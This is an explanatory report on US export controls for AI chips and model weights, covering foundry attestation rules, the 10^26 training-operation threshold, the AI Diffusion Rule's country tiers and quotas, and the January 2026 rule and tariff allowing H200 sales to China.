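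According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, both kinds of transistor attestation are now unavailable if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in the country groups that include China and Russia. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Only an approved or authorized designer's own attestation can still rebut the presumption.

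A Brazilian startup might design a security-camera chip with 5 billion transistors and have TSMC make and package it in Taiwan. In 2025 TSMC could have attested that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and shipped it to Brazil without a license. Now, for the same chip, either the startup has to get approval from BIS or TSMC has to apply for a license.

The purpose is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and order the pieces from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. 이 reported that smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the routes BIS closed, and that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

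Chinese designers face the harshest result, because they can't become approved or authorized either. In 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi introduced the XRING O1, a TSMC-made phone chip with 19 billion transistors. If the Korean account of the rule is right, a foundry must now presume that a new chip like this is an AI chip for data centers, and no attestation can rebut that presumption.

### What the proxies catch and miss

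Transistor count is a crude guide to computing power. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion, but its TPP is far below 1,600. A foundry would still have to treat the M3 Max as an AI chip unless an approved designer vouched for it.

The transistor test could also clear an advanced chip, which is the more serious error. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, or about 198 for every billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip with 8 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,600, the level at which 3A090.a can begin to apply, and its performance density would be more than three times the required 5.92. A chip with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,700, more than an A100's. Both would pass the test. A small designer would struggle to match Nvidia's efficiency, but Huawei might not. The H100's figures make it hard to accept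 BIS's view that a chip below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

Such a chip would still fall under 3A090.a, and a designer who concealed its performance would be breaking the law. But anyone who deceived TSMC on Huawei's behalf was breaking the law too. BIS wrote the rule so that the control wouldn't depend on customers telling the truth, but for small, efficient chips it still did.

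No transistor limit could fix this completely, because a foundry can't always tell a controlled chip from an uncontrolled one by counting transistors. Nvidia's L4 and L2 use the same die, with about 36 billion transistors. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and falls under 3A090.a, while the L2, with part of its computing power disabled, falls just outside the entry.

The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order for the chips that ended up at Huawei. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chip. The rough estimate, based only on the process and the die's area, would very likely have put a large AI die made with TSMC's 7-nanometer process above 30 billion transistors. For a large die from an unfamiliar customer, that estimate is a much better check than a data sheet.

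Companies on the approved list can still rely on a chip's data sheet. The H20's die is as large as the H100's, so a transistor count would have marked the H20 as a likely AI chip. But Nvidia is an approved designer, and its data sheet correctly showed that the H20 was outside 3A090.a. The foundry rule helps BIS apply that entry's thresholds, including to chips whose makers might lie, but it doesn't fix gaps in the thresholds themselves.

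## The 2025 threshold for model weights and the country quotas

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Donald Trump's inauguration. The rule went beyond chips and the factories that make them, and set limits on the computation used to train an AI model and on the total computing power that a country or company could buy. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

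### ECCN 4E091

The entry for model weights, 4E091, covered any AI model trained with at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. An October 2023 executive order had set the same threshold for requiring developers to report to the government. A company needed a license to send the weights to any country, and the application faced a presumption of denial if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and 18 allies.

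American and allied companies, however, could receive the weights without a license anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries if they stored them in a sufficiently secure facility, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI laws. An American developer could therefore run its best model in its own data center in Brazil, but it could not expect permission to give the weights to a Brazilian company. The Brazilian company could still use the model over the internet, which the rule did not restrict.

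The security standards required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined interface there, such as one for sending questions and receiving answers. For a model whose weights take up one terabyte, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, which a popular chatbot easily exceeds.

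BIS officials said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that they wanted to keep advanced models from people who might use them to develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS had already seen Chinese companies buy chips through foreign subsidiaries and thought weights would be even easier to divert.

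BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad. It treated weights as a product of the chips that produced them, so a closed model trained in France on controlled chips came under US rules if training took at least 10^26 operations. Gibson Dunn called the claim's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would all learn of it or comply.

### Counting training operations

The technical notes to 4E091, preserved in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, explain the count with a very simple model. For each piece of training data, the model first makes a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2 operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes another 4. A model with N weights that trains on D pieces of data therefore uses about:

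training operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes Trinity Large, a model that has 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens, so the count is 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^24, which is about one seventy-fifth of the threshold. Using all 400 billion weights by mistake would give a figure 30 times too high, though still below the threshold.

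A model close to 10^26 would have to be much larger. Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 500 billion weights for each token. With 33 trillion tokens, the count is 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Later training also counts, so fine-tuning on another 350 billion tokens would bring the model under control. The formula leaves out some of a real language model's computation, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. BIS wanted all the steps counted, so a developer this close to the threshold could not safely rely on the formula.

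Unlike TPP, the count also leaves out bit length. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched to 8-bit training would reach 10^26 in about half the time, though the chip's TPP would stay the same.

By 2025 the threshold was within reach of the richest developers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed performs 10^26 operations in about a month, and Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of that size in 2024. Several leading models have very probably passed the threshold since then, but outsiders cannot reliably count them because the largest developers rarely publish their training figures. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimated that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, with a plausible range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. With the same relative uncertainty,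 a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 operations could have used far fewer than the threshold or three times as many.

Each developer knew its own count, and BIS could have asked for it. But a foreign government or a cloud company trying to follow the rule often would not have known whether someone else's model was covered.

### Open models and the moving threshold

The EAR do not cover published information, so 4E091 did not apply to open models, whose developers publish the weights. As a result, a developer needed a license to send its weights to one company in Brazil, and would probably not get it, but could publish them for the whole world, including China, without a license.

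Companies could also train an open model further and keep the result secret. The new model fell under 4E091 only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a moving threshold, whichever was higher.

BIS included that moving threshold because it saw little point in restricting a closed model if anyone could download an equally good one. Under Note 2 to the entry, officials or exporters would:

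1. Identify the most advanced open model.
2. Measure its capability with an average of widely used benchmarks.
3. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.

4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needed no license, and a company could add up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations to an open model. Better training methods would normally lower the estimate over time, but the note did not allow this, so that a model would not become controlled after its developer had classified it. Exporters could ask BIS to classify a model or do it themselves, using any published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

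BIS's press release described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models", but the entry compared the number of operations used in training. In the example above, a developer with excellent secret methods might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model better than any open one, and would need no license. A less skilled developer might use 4 × 10^26 to train a model worse than the open one and would still need a license.

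Open models could also become much better without moving the threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it said came close to its closed model o4-mini on standard tests. The training run took 2.1 million hours of H100 time. Even if every chip had run at its full 16-bit speed throughout, that would be about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of 10^26. If published methods can produce a model this good with so little computation, the estimate in Note 2 stays below 10^26 and does not change the threshold.

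The best closed models have also stayed ahead of the open ones. The ten highest-ranked models in Epoch AI's *Models*, all released between March and September 2026, have closed weights. The exclusion would have exempted some weaker closed models at most, and only if open developers had needed enormous amounts of computation to catch up.

### Distillation and computation at the time of use

The argument for a threshold based on training computation is that more computation generally makes a model more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that developers can measure training computation fairly cheaply, and that a developer who reduces it to avoid a rule will usually get a weaker model. That makes the threshold harder to game than one based on chip-to-chip transfer rate, which Nvidia cut in the A800 without making the chip much less useful to buyers.

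But a developer can also improve a model by distillation, or training it on the output of a better model. The new model's operation count does not include the computation used to train the better model. BIS therefore required an adjustment. If more than 10 percent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model and to generate the data. A small model trained with 10^25 operations, half of them on unpublished answers from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, would have a count of more than 2.1 × 10^26.

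The 10 percent limit was probably too high. Five days after BIS published the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small open models that it had made much better at reasoning by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the examples would total 8 billion tokens, or about 0.05 percent of the roughly 15 trillion on which the original developers had trained some of those models. R1 was an open model, so its training would not have counted, but a developer could do the same with a closed one. A developer that prepared examples with a rival's closed model over the internet would also usually not know how many operations to add.

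Developers can also get better answers by having a model use more computation on each question. A "reasoning" model may write 20,000 tokens of intermediate steps before a reply that would otherwise take 200, which requires roughly a hundred times as much computation. This extra computation did not count toward the 10^26 threshold because it happens after training. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Part of the improvement came from additional training, which did count, and Epoch's figures do not separate the two effects. Still, a model trained with a given number of operations may be much more capable in 2026 than one trained with the same number in early 2024.

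Anyone who obtains the weights still needs chips to run a model this way, so the chip controls limit some of the danger that 4E091 did not cover. This is one reason to consider the two controls together.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, had already objected to computing power as a measure of risk. It responded to a BIS proposal to make developers report on large models, and it recommended performance thresholds that would change as AI improved. Performance is more closely related to risk, but it is easier to manipulate, because a developer can prepare a model to do badly on a known test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats training computation as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. BIS relied on it more heavily. Under 4E091, a model trained with more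 than 10^26 operations faced a license requirement for every destination, with no later step to assess whether that particular model was dangerous.

### Three groups of countries

In 2023 BIS had acknowledged that a buyer could get around limits on single chips by networking many of them. The Diffusion Rule was its first attempt to limit the total. It required a license for the most powerful data center chips, those in 3A090.a, for every destination in the world, and then sorted destinations into what lawyers called three tiers:

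| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies | License exception for local and allied companies | License exception if stored securely |
| 2 | Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a quota, then a policy of denial | Presumption of denial for local companies |
| 3 | Macau and the D:5 countries | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

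Twelve of the 18 allies were in Europe: Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A data center's tier depended on where its owner was headquartered as well as where it was located, so a Chinese company's data center in Germany was in tier 3.

BIS set the quotas in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips. The figures look arbitrary until one divides them by 15,824, the TPP of an H100:

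| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company and year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| Each tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, start of 2025 | 633 million | About 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
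| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 320,000 |

The quotas are measured in TPP, so they cover fewer of the faster chips. A country's basic quota would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

The country quota mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted. A tier 2 country could have exceeded its quota of 50,000 H100s, or twice that with assurances, because small orders did not count toward it. Neither did the allocations of approved companies, which BIS called "national validated end users". Three such companies in one country could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027.

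To pass vetting, an applicant had to disclose its data center's customers, cut its dependence on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment, and show how it could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested checking this by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. If the applicant was based in a tier 2 country, that country's government also needed an arrangement with the US government. Gibson Dunn reported that BIS set the company quotas about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

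American and allied cloud companies could get a single approval to build almost anywhere. They could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any single non-tier-1 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with a million H100s could have had up to 70,000 each in India and Brazil, but no more than 250,000 across all tier 2 countries.

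The small-order exception was the easiest part to abuse. A buyer only had to certify that it was within its annual limit and would follow the rules. BIS counted a parent and its subsidiaries as one company, but ten shell companies with no visible connection could together have bought 17,000 H100s a year. But exporters had to tell BIS in advance about shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, which would have given officials a chance to notice.

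### The case for the quotas, and the objections

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that supported the rule, argued in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* that controlling computing power was the most promising way to steer AI toward America and its partners, because developing and running the most advanced models takes a great deal of it. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the best models in the United States and closely allied countries. The quotas also gave other governments a reason to tighten their own controls, since they could double their allocation by doing so.

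The quotas addressed a weakness. Without a limit on totals, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a large data center in a third country, so the chips never had to enter China. The rule also required companies that used its exceptions to restrict the training of the most advanced models for outsiders.

But many of the countries in tier 2 were American allies, including Israel and several members of NATO and the European Union. Poland, for example, had been able to buy these chips without a license, and would now have a quota while neighboring Germany had none. Although the European Union is a single market, a company moving controlled chips from Germany to Poland would have needed a license from Washington or an exception. Gibson Dunn explained that BIS had grouped countries by whether their governments had adopted similar controls on chips and computing power, not by how friendly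 they were. This is a defensible way to judge diversion risk, though it is hard to explain to the allies placed in tier 2.

*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, criticized the use of one quota for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", and predicted a compliance nightmare. With a uniform figure, BIS did not have to justify a separate number for each government. But 50,000 H100s would be a tight limit for India (1.4 billion people) and would not constrain the Solomon Islands (fewer than a million).

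*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that tier 2 countries would slowly drift away from American technology. It added that the exemption for published weights would give these countries an incentive to turn to open models, which would benefit China as the leading contributor to them. The incentive from 4E091 itself was weak, since it applied only to developers that could afford 10^26 operations, and few of those were in tier 2. The worry about chip buyers is more convincing, because a government planning a data center for 2030 had no assurance that it could still get American chips after the quota ran out in 2027.

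### Eighteen months without enforcement

Lawyers expected much of the rule to survive the change of administration. ArentFox Schiff did not expect BIS to reverse course soon, given the number of China hawks around Trump. Gibson Dunn advised companies to plan for the rule.

On May 13, 2025, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS also promised to formally rescind the rule in the Federal Register and issue a replacement (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The public comment period on the rule still had two days left.

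The replacement was slow to follow the announcement. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). According to the government's agenda of planned rules, it would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined framework. The agenda did not specify which portions, so the public could not tell whether BIS meant to keep a control on model weights. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks after sending it (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

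In the meantime, the regulations required an American developer to get a license before giving a Brazilian company the weights of a covered model, although BIS had said it would not punish anyone for going without one. That promise did not bind a later administration. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so officials who took office in 2029 could still have pursued an export made without a license in early 2026.

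On May 12, 2026, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decided that the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO reasoned that BIS had in effect suspended the license requirements for everyone. BIS had never sent the announcement to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. A company could argue that it had relied on the announcement, but Pillsbury still saw a risk, including under General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods that one knows were exported illegally. Later buyers or servicers of the chips could therefore have been at risk too.

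Exporters who ignored the Diffusion Rule also risked breaking the older rules, because BIS had rewritten some of them to fit it. One was the 2023 license requirement for the most powerful chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, which BIS had moved from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6 (Holland & Knight, 2026). An exporter that disregarded the new text in 742.6 and looked in 744.23 would find no license requirement for an H100 bound for a Chinese company in Singapore. BIS did not confirm that such a chip still needed a license until its guidance of May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

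BIS was still building on the Diffusion Rule's text in January 2026. When it eased the review of chip sales to China that month, it amended a paragraph of section 742.6 that the rule had rewritten (Federal Register, 2026).

BIS finally removed 4E091, the country quotas and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its rule on remote access to data centers. It did not mention the removal in its press release. It replaced the worldwide license requirement for chips with the older list of countries, plus five more. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS also kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. One is a license exception that lets private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store them. The industry needs this exception because a chip may cross several borders before it is finished. The other extends American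 jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going.

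## The January 2026 rule that opened sales of more powerful chips to China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China if the US government received 25 percent of the money. BIS put a rule into effect 38 days later, on January 15, 2026. It skipped prior public comment under the same exemption that lets it restrict chips quickly. BIS had invited comments after it tightened the controls in 2022 and 2023, but it did not do so this time.

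### What an exporter has to show

BIS kept the license requirement and changed only how officials review applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Officials now decide case by case if the exporter supplies a set of certifications, though they can refuse even an application that meets every condition. An application that fails any condition still faces a presumption of denial.

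The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A shipment directly from a Taiwanese factory to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a shipment to a Chinese company's data center in another country. Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shenzhen than in Singapore, although American officials could inspect the chips more easily in Singapore. BIS did not explain why it treats the two locations differently.

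The Bureau of Industry and Security set these main conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- China and Macau together may receive no more than half as much of the product, in aggregate TPP, as American customers have received since it went on sale.
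- The chips must not be for a military or weapons use, and the buyer must not be a military end user or on the Entity List. No such party may use the chips remotely either.
- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
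- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

China may receive up to half as many units of a chip as American customers have received, so if they have received 2 million, China may receive 1 million. Each model has its own allowance, so there is no limit on the total across models. The allowance depends on how well a chip has sold in America rather than how dangerous it is. Because a chip with no American customers has an allowance of zero, the limit removes the incentive to design special versions for China, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800.

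Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes many of its models. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop it from publishing a model it trained on licensed H200s, because publication gives the weights to everyone.

BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, by any methods it considers appropriate, but much of the information about a buyer comes from the buyer. The laboratory is more independent, since it cannot have a stake in the sale and BIS can disqualify it at any time. BIS said in a press release, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026), that the tests would verify a chip's "performance and security", but the specifications it listed for the laboratory to confirm are all measures of performance, such as TPP and memory capacity.

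### The H200, the MI325X and the B200

The H200 has the H100's computing speed but faster memory, so its TPP is the same, 15,824. AMD rates its MI325X at about 1,307.4 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 20,918 (1,307.4 × 16). Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Review of an application for China |
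|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 GB/s | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

The H200 is well inside both limits, and the B200 is well outside them. The MI325X is 82 points, or 0.4 percent, below the TPP limit.

All four chips far exceed the TPP of 4,800 at which 3A090.a applies to any data center chip. Tom's Hardware described the H200 as roughly six times more powerful than the H20, the chip that BIS had restricted by letter nine months earlier. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. The H200 is only about 20 percent faster at generating text for a single user, which depends on memory bandwidth, so the change matters most for training.

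### A limit drawn around two products

BIS gave its reasons in a few sentences. It cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding the "capabilities or supply capacity" of the United States. BIS was now judging risk by whether the United States would stay ahead, whereas in 2022 and 2023 it had asked whether a chip could help China train advanced AI for military use.

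The newer theory supports the volume limit and the priority for American customers, but it does not explain why the TPP limit is 21,000. BIS did not explain either performance limit, or why it could now approve a chip with a TPP more than three times its 2023 threshold. Any TPP limit between about 20,900 and 36,000 would have allowed the MI325X and excluded the B200.

The tariff that collects the 25 percent makes the origin of the numbers fairly plain. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, it applies to chips in either of two brackets:

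- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

The H200 fits the first bracket and the MI325X fits the second. Officials concerned with risk in general would be unlikely to choose a bracket only 300 points wide. The law firm concluded that officials meant the tariff for these two chips, and BIS gave them as its examples in the export rule. The most likely explanation is that Trump promised to allow the H200 and comparable chips from AMD, and officials then chose numbers to fit them.

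The advantages of a limit like this are that companies can tell which chips qualify and that the H200 is a generation behind the chips American developers now buy. The weakness is that other chips can qualify too. Nvidia builds the B200 from two dies, and a one-die version would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, both within the limits.

In the rule's summary, BIS restricted the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, which would exclude a new one-die Blackwell. But BIS left that restriction out of the amended regulations. If Nvidia launched such a chip in America in 2027, it could argue that the regulations entitled it to case-by-case review of exports equal to up to half its American sales. Officials could still refuse, but they would have to reject each application individually.

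### The 15 percent and the 25 percent

The government first asked for a share of chip revenue, 15 percent, in August 2025, when it began licensing the H20 again. TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025) reported that Harrell had looked for a precedent and found none. The closest was a fee of a few thousand dollars that companies such as Boeing pay to cover staff time spent reviewing fighter aircraft exports. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses did not state the revenue share as a condition.

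For the H200, the government replaced this informal arrangement with a tariff on imports. It may seem strange to collect money on sales to China that way, but the export rule makes it possible:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. A direct shipment to China would face a presumption of denial.
2. Nvidia brings the chip to the United States for the laboratory test.
3. On arrival, the importer pays a tariff of 25 percent of the chip's value.
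4. The laboratory tests a sample, and the shipment goes on to China.

Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026). The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, startups, research, repairs, consumers, industry and public bodies. It also denies importers "drawback", the refund they can often claim when they export goods on which they have paid duty. Otherwise, Nvidia might have recovered the tariff when the chips left for China.

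The tariff brackets are so narrow that they miss some chips eligible for case-by-case review. The H100 is eligible, but its memory is too slow for either bracket, so Nvidia could send one to China by the same route without paying the 25 percent tariff. AMD's MI300X, the MI325X's predecessor, is not covered by the tariff for the same reason.

In December 2025, TBPN Digest (2025) reported an Nvidia estimate of $20 billion in annual sales to China, which would bring the government about $5 billion. Nvidia's actual licensed sales were much lower, at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. The tariff on those sales would be about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at the price Nvidia received.

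### Is the tariff legal?

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. Few prohibitions in the statute are this specific, and no court has interpreted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the arguments on each side. Critics can argue that the phrase also covers charges under other statutes. Trump issued the tariff proclamation the day before the export rule took effect, and it imposes the 25 percent he had announced on the chips he had promised to allow. Defenders can reply that the tariff might also apply to some chips for use in America, and would not apply to an H200 made in America and sold to China.

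Both replies are weak in practice. The exemptions cover almost every conceivable American use. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the tariff as falling on chips for customers outside the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

A second objection to the same defense is constitutional. The Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has read it broadly. The Court struck down a tax on bills of lading (the shipping documents that accompany cargo) because every export shipment needs one. It has also rejected taxes on insurance for export voyages. The government may charge exporters for services it provides, but the charge has to match the cost of the service. A quarter of a chip's value does not appear to match the cost of a laboratory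 test, and the administration does not seem to have argued that it does.

The government's better answer is that it collects the money when the chips enter the United States, not when they leave. A court might accept that if it considered only the form of the tax, but one that considered its purpose would notice that these chips would probably never enter the country if BIS did not require the test.

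The tariff's legal basis is also open to question. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court confirmed in February 2026 that this power includes tariffs. The proclamation rests on a finding that America depends too heavily on foreign chips, but a tariff on chips that stay only long enough to be tested does little to reduce that dependence. The Congressional Research Service suggested that critics might describe the arrangement as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" instead of the reverse. Defenders can say that the tariff gives chipmakers a reason to manufacture in America, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on such questions.

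The objections on the fee and the Export Clause seem stronger than the replies, but a court may never rule on them. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing them licenses. Lawfare argued that others could show an injury, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, and American buyers whose orders arrive late or cost more. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware over the arrangement, but only for access to company records.

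### What BIS approved and what reached China

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish records of the license applications. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also said some of Nvidia's requests involved possible fronts for chip smuggling.

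The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. If all the chips BIS approved for China in those six months were H200s, their total TPP would be about 13.9 billion. That is nearly 18 times the basic allowance of 790 million that a country such as Poland would have had for three years under the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, listed approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had carried out any serious security review. The approvals did not necessarily break the export rule, because BIS applies its own definition of a military end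 user instead of the Pentagon's list. Commerce answered that the January rule had added significant security requirements for applicants.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached users in mainland China. The entries in the released records are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that deliveries to the mainland and Hong Kong had been "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

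By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had set up its own case-by-case licenses for importing the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The companies had few places to put those chips, because BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies in third countries. Hong Kong satisfies both governments' rules because it is outside the mainland and BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020.

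In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. AsiaOne also summarized an earlier report in The Information that Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000 in all. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to run finished models on Chinese processors where possible.

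On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She had taken over after Jensen Huang resigned the week before. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The reported numbers are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s for the $2.4 billion it reported that quarter, each would have cost $4,000. A server with eight of them was selling in China for more than 6 million yuan, or about $100,000 per chip, though that is a black-market price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the estimate of the stock is too high.

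How long a large training run would take depends on how many of the approved chips are delivered. At 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, Tencent's 150,000 approved chips could perform 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlling model weights, in about three weeks. With 10,000 chips, the same training run would take almost ten months.

### The case for selling, and the case against

Huang argued for years that the controls would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quoted him as calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede that market. Nvidia gains from this view, but the argument does not depend on its motives. Chinese developers who buy the H200 keep writing software for American chips, and the money they spend on it does not go to Huawei. BIS also learns who has the chips and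 where they are when sales are licensed, but not when chips are smuggled. And if the volume limit holds, American customers get at least two of every three H200s sold in the two countries, and also have the newer Blackwell chips.

Beijing's response is the best evidence for this side. Chinese officials held back chips that their own companies badly wanted, because they worried about dependence on American technology.

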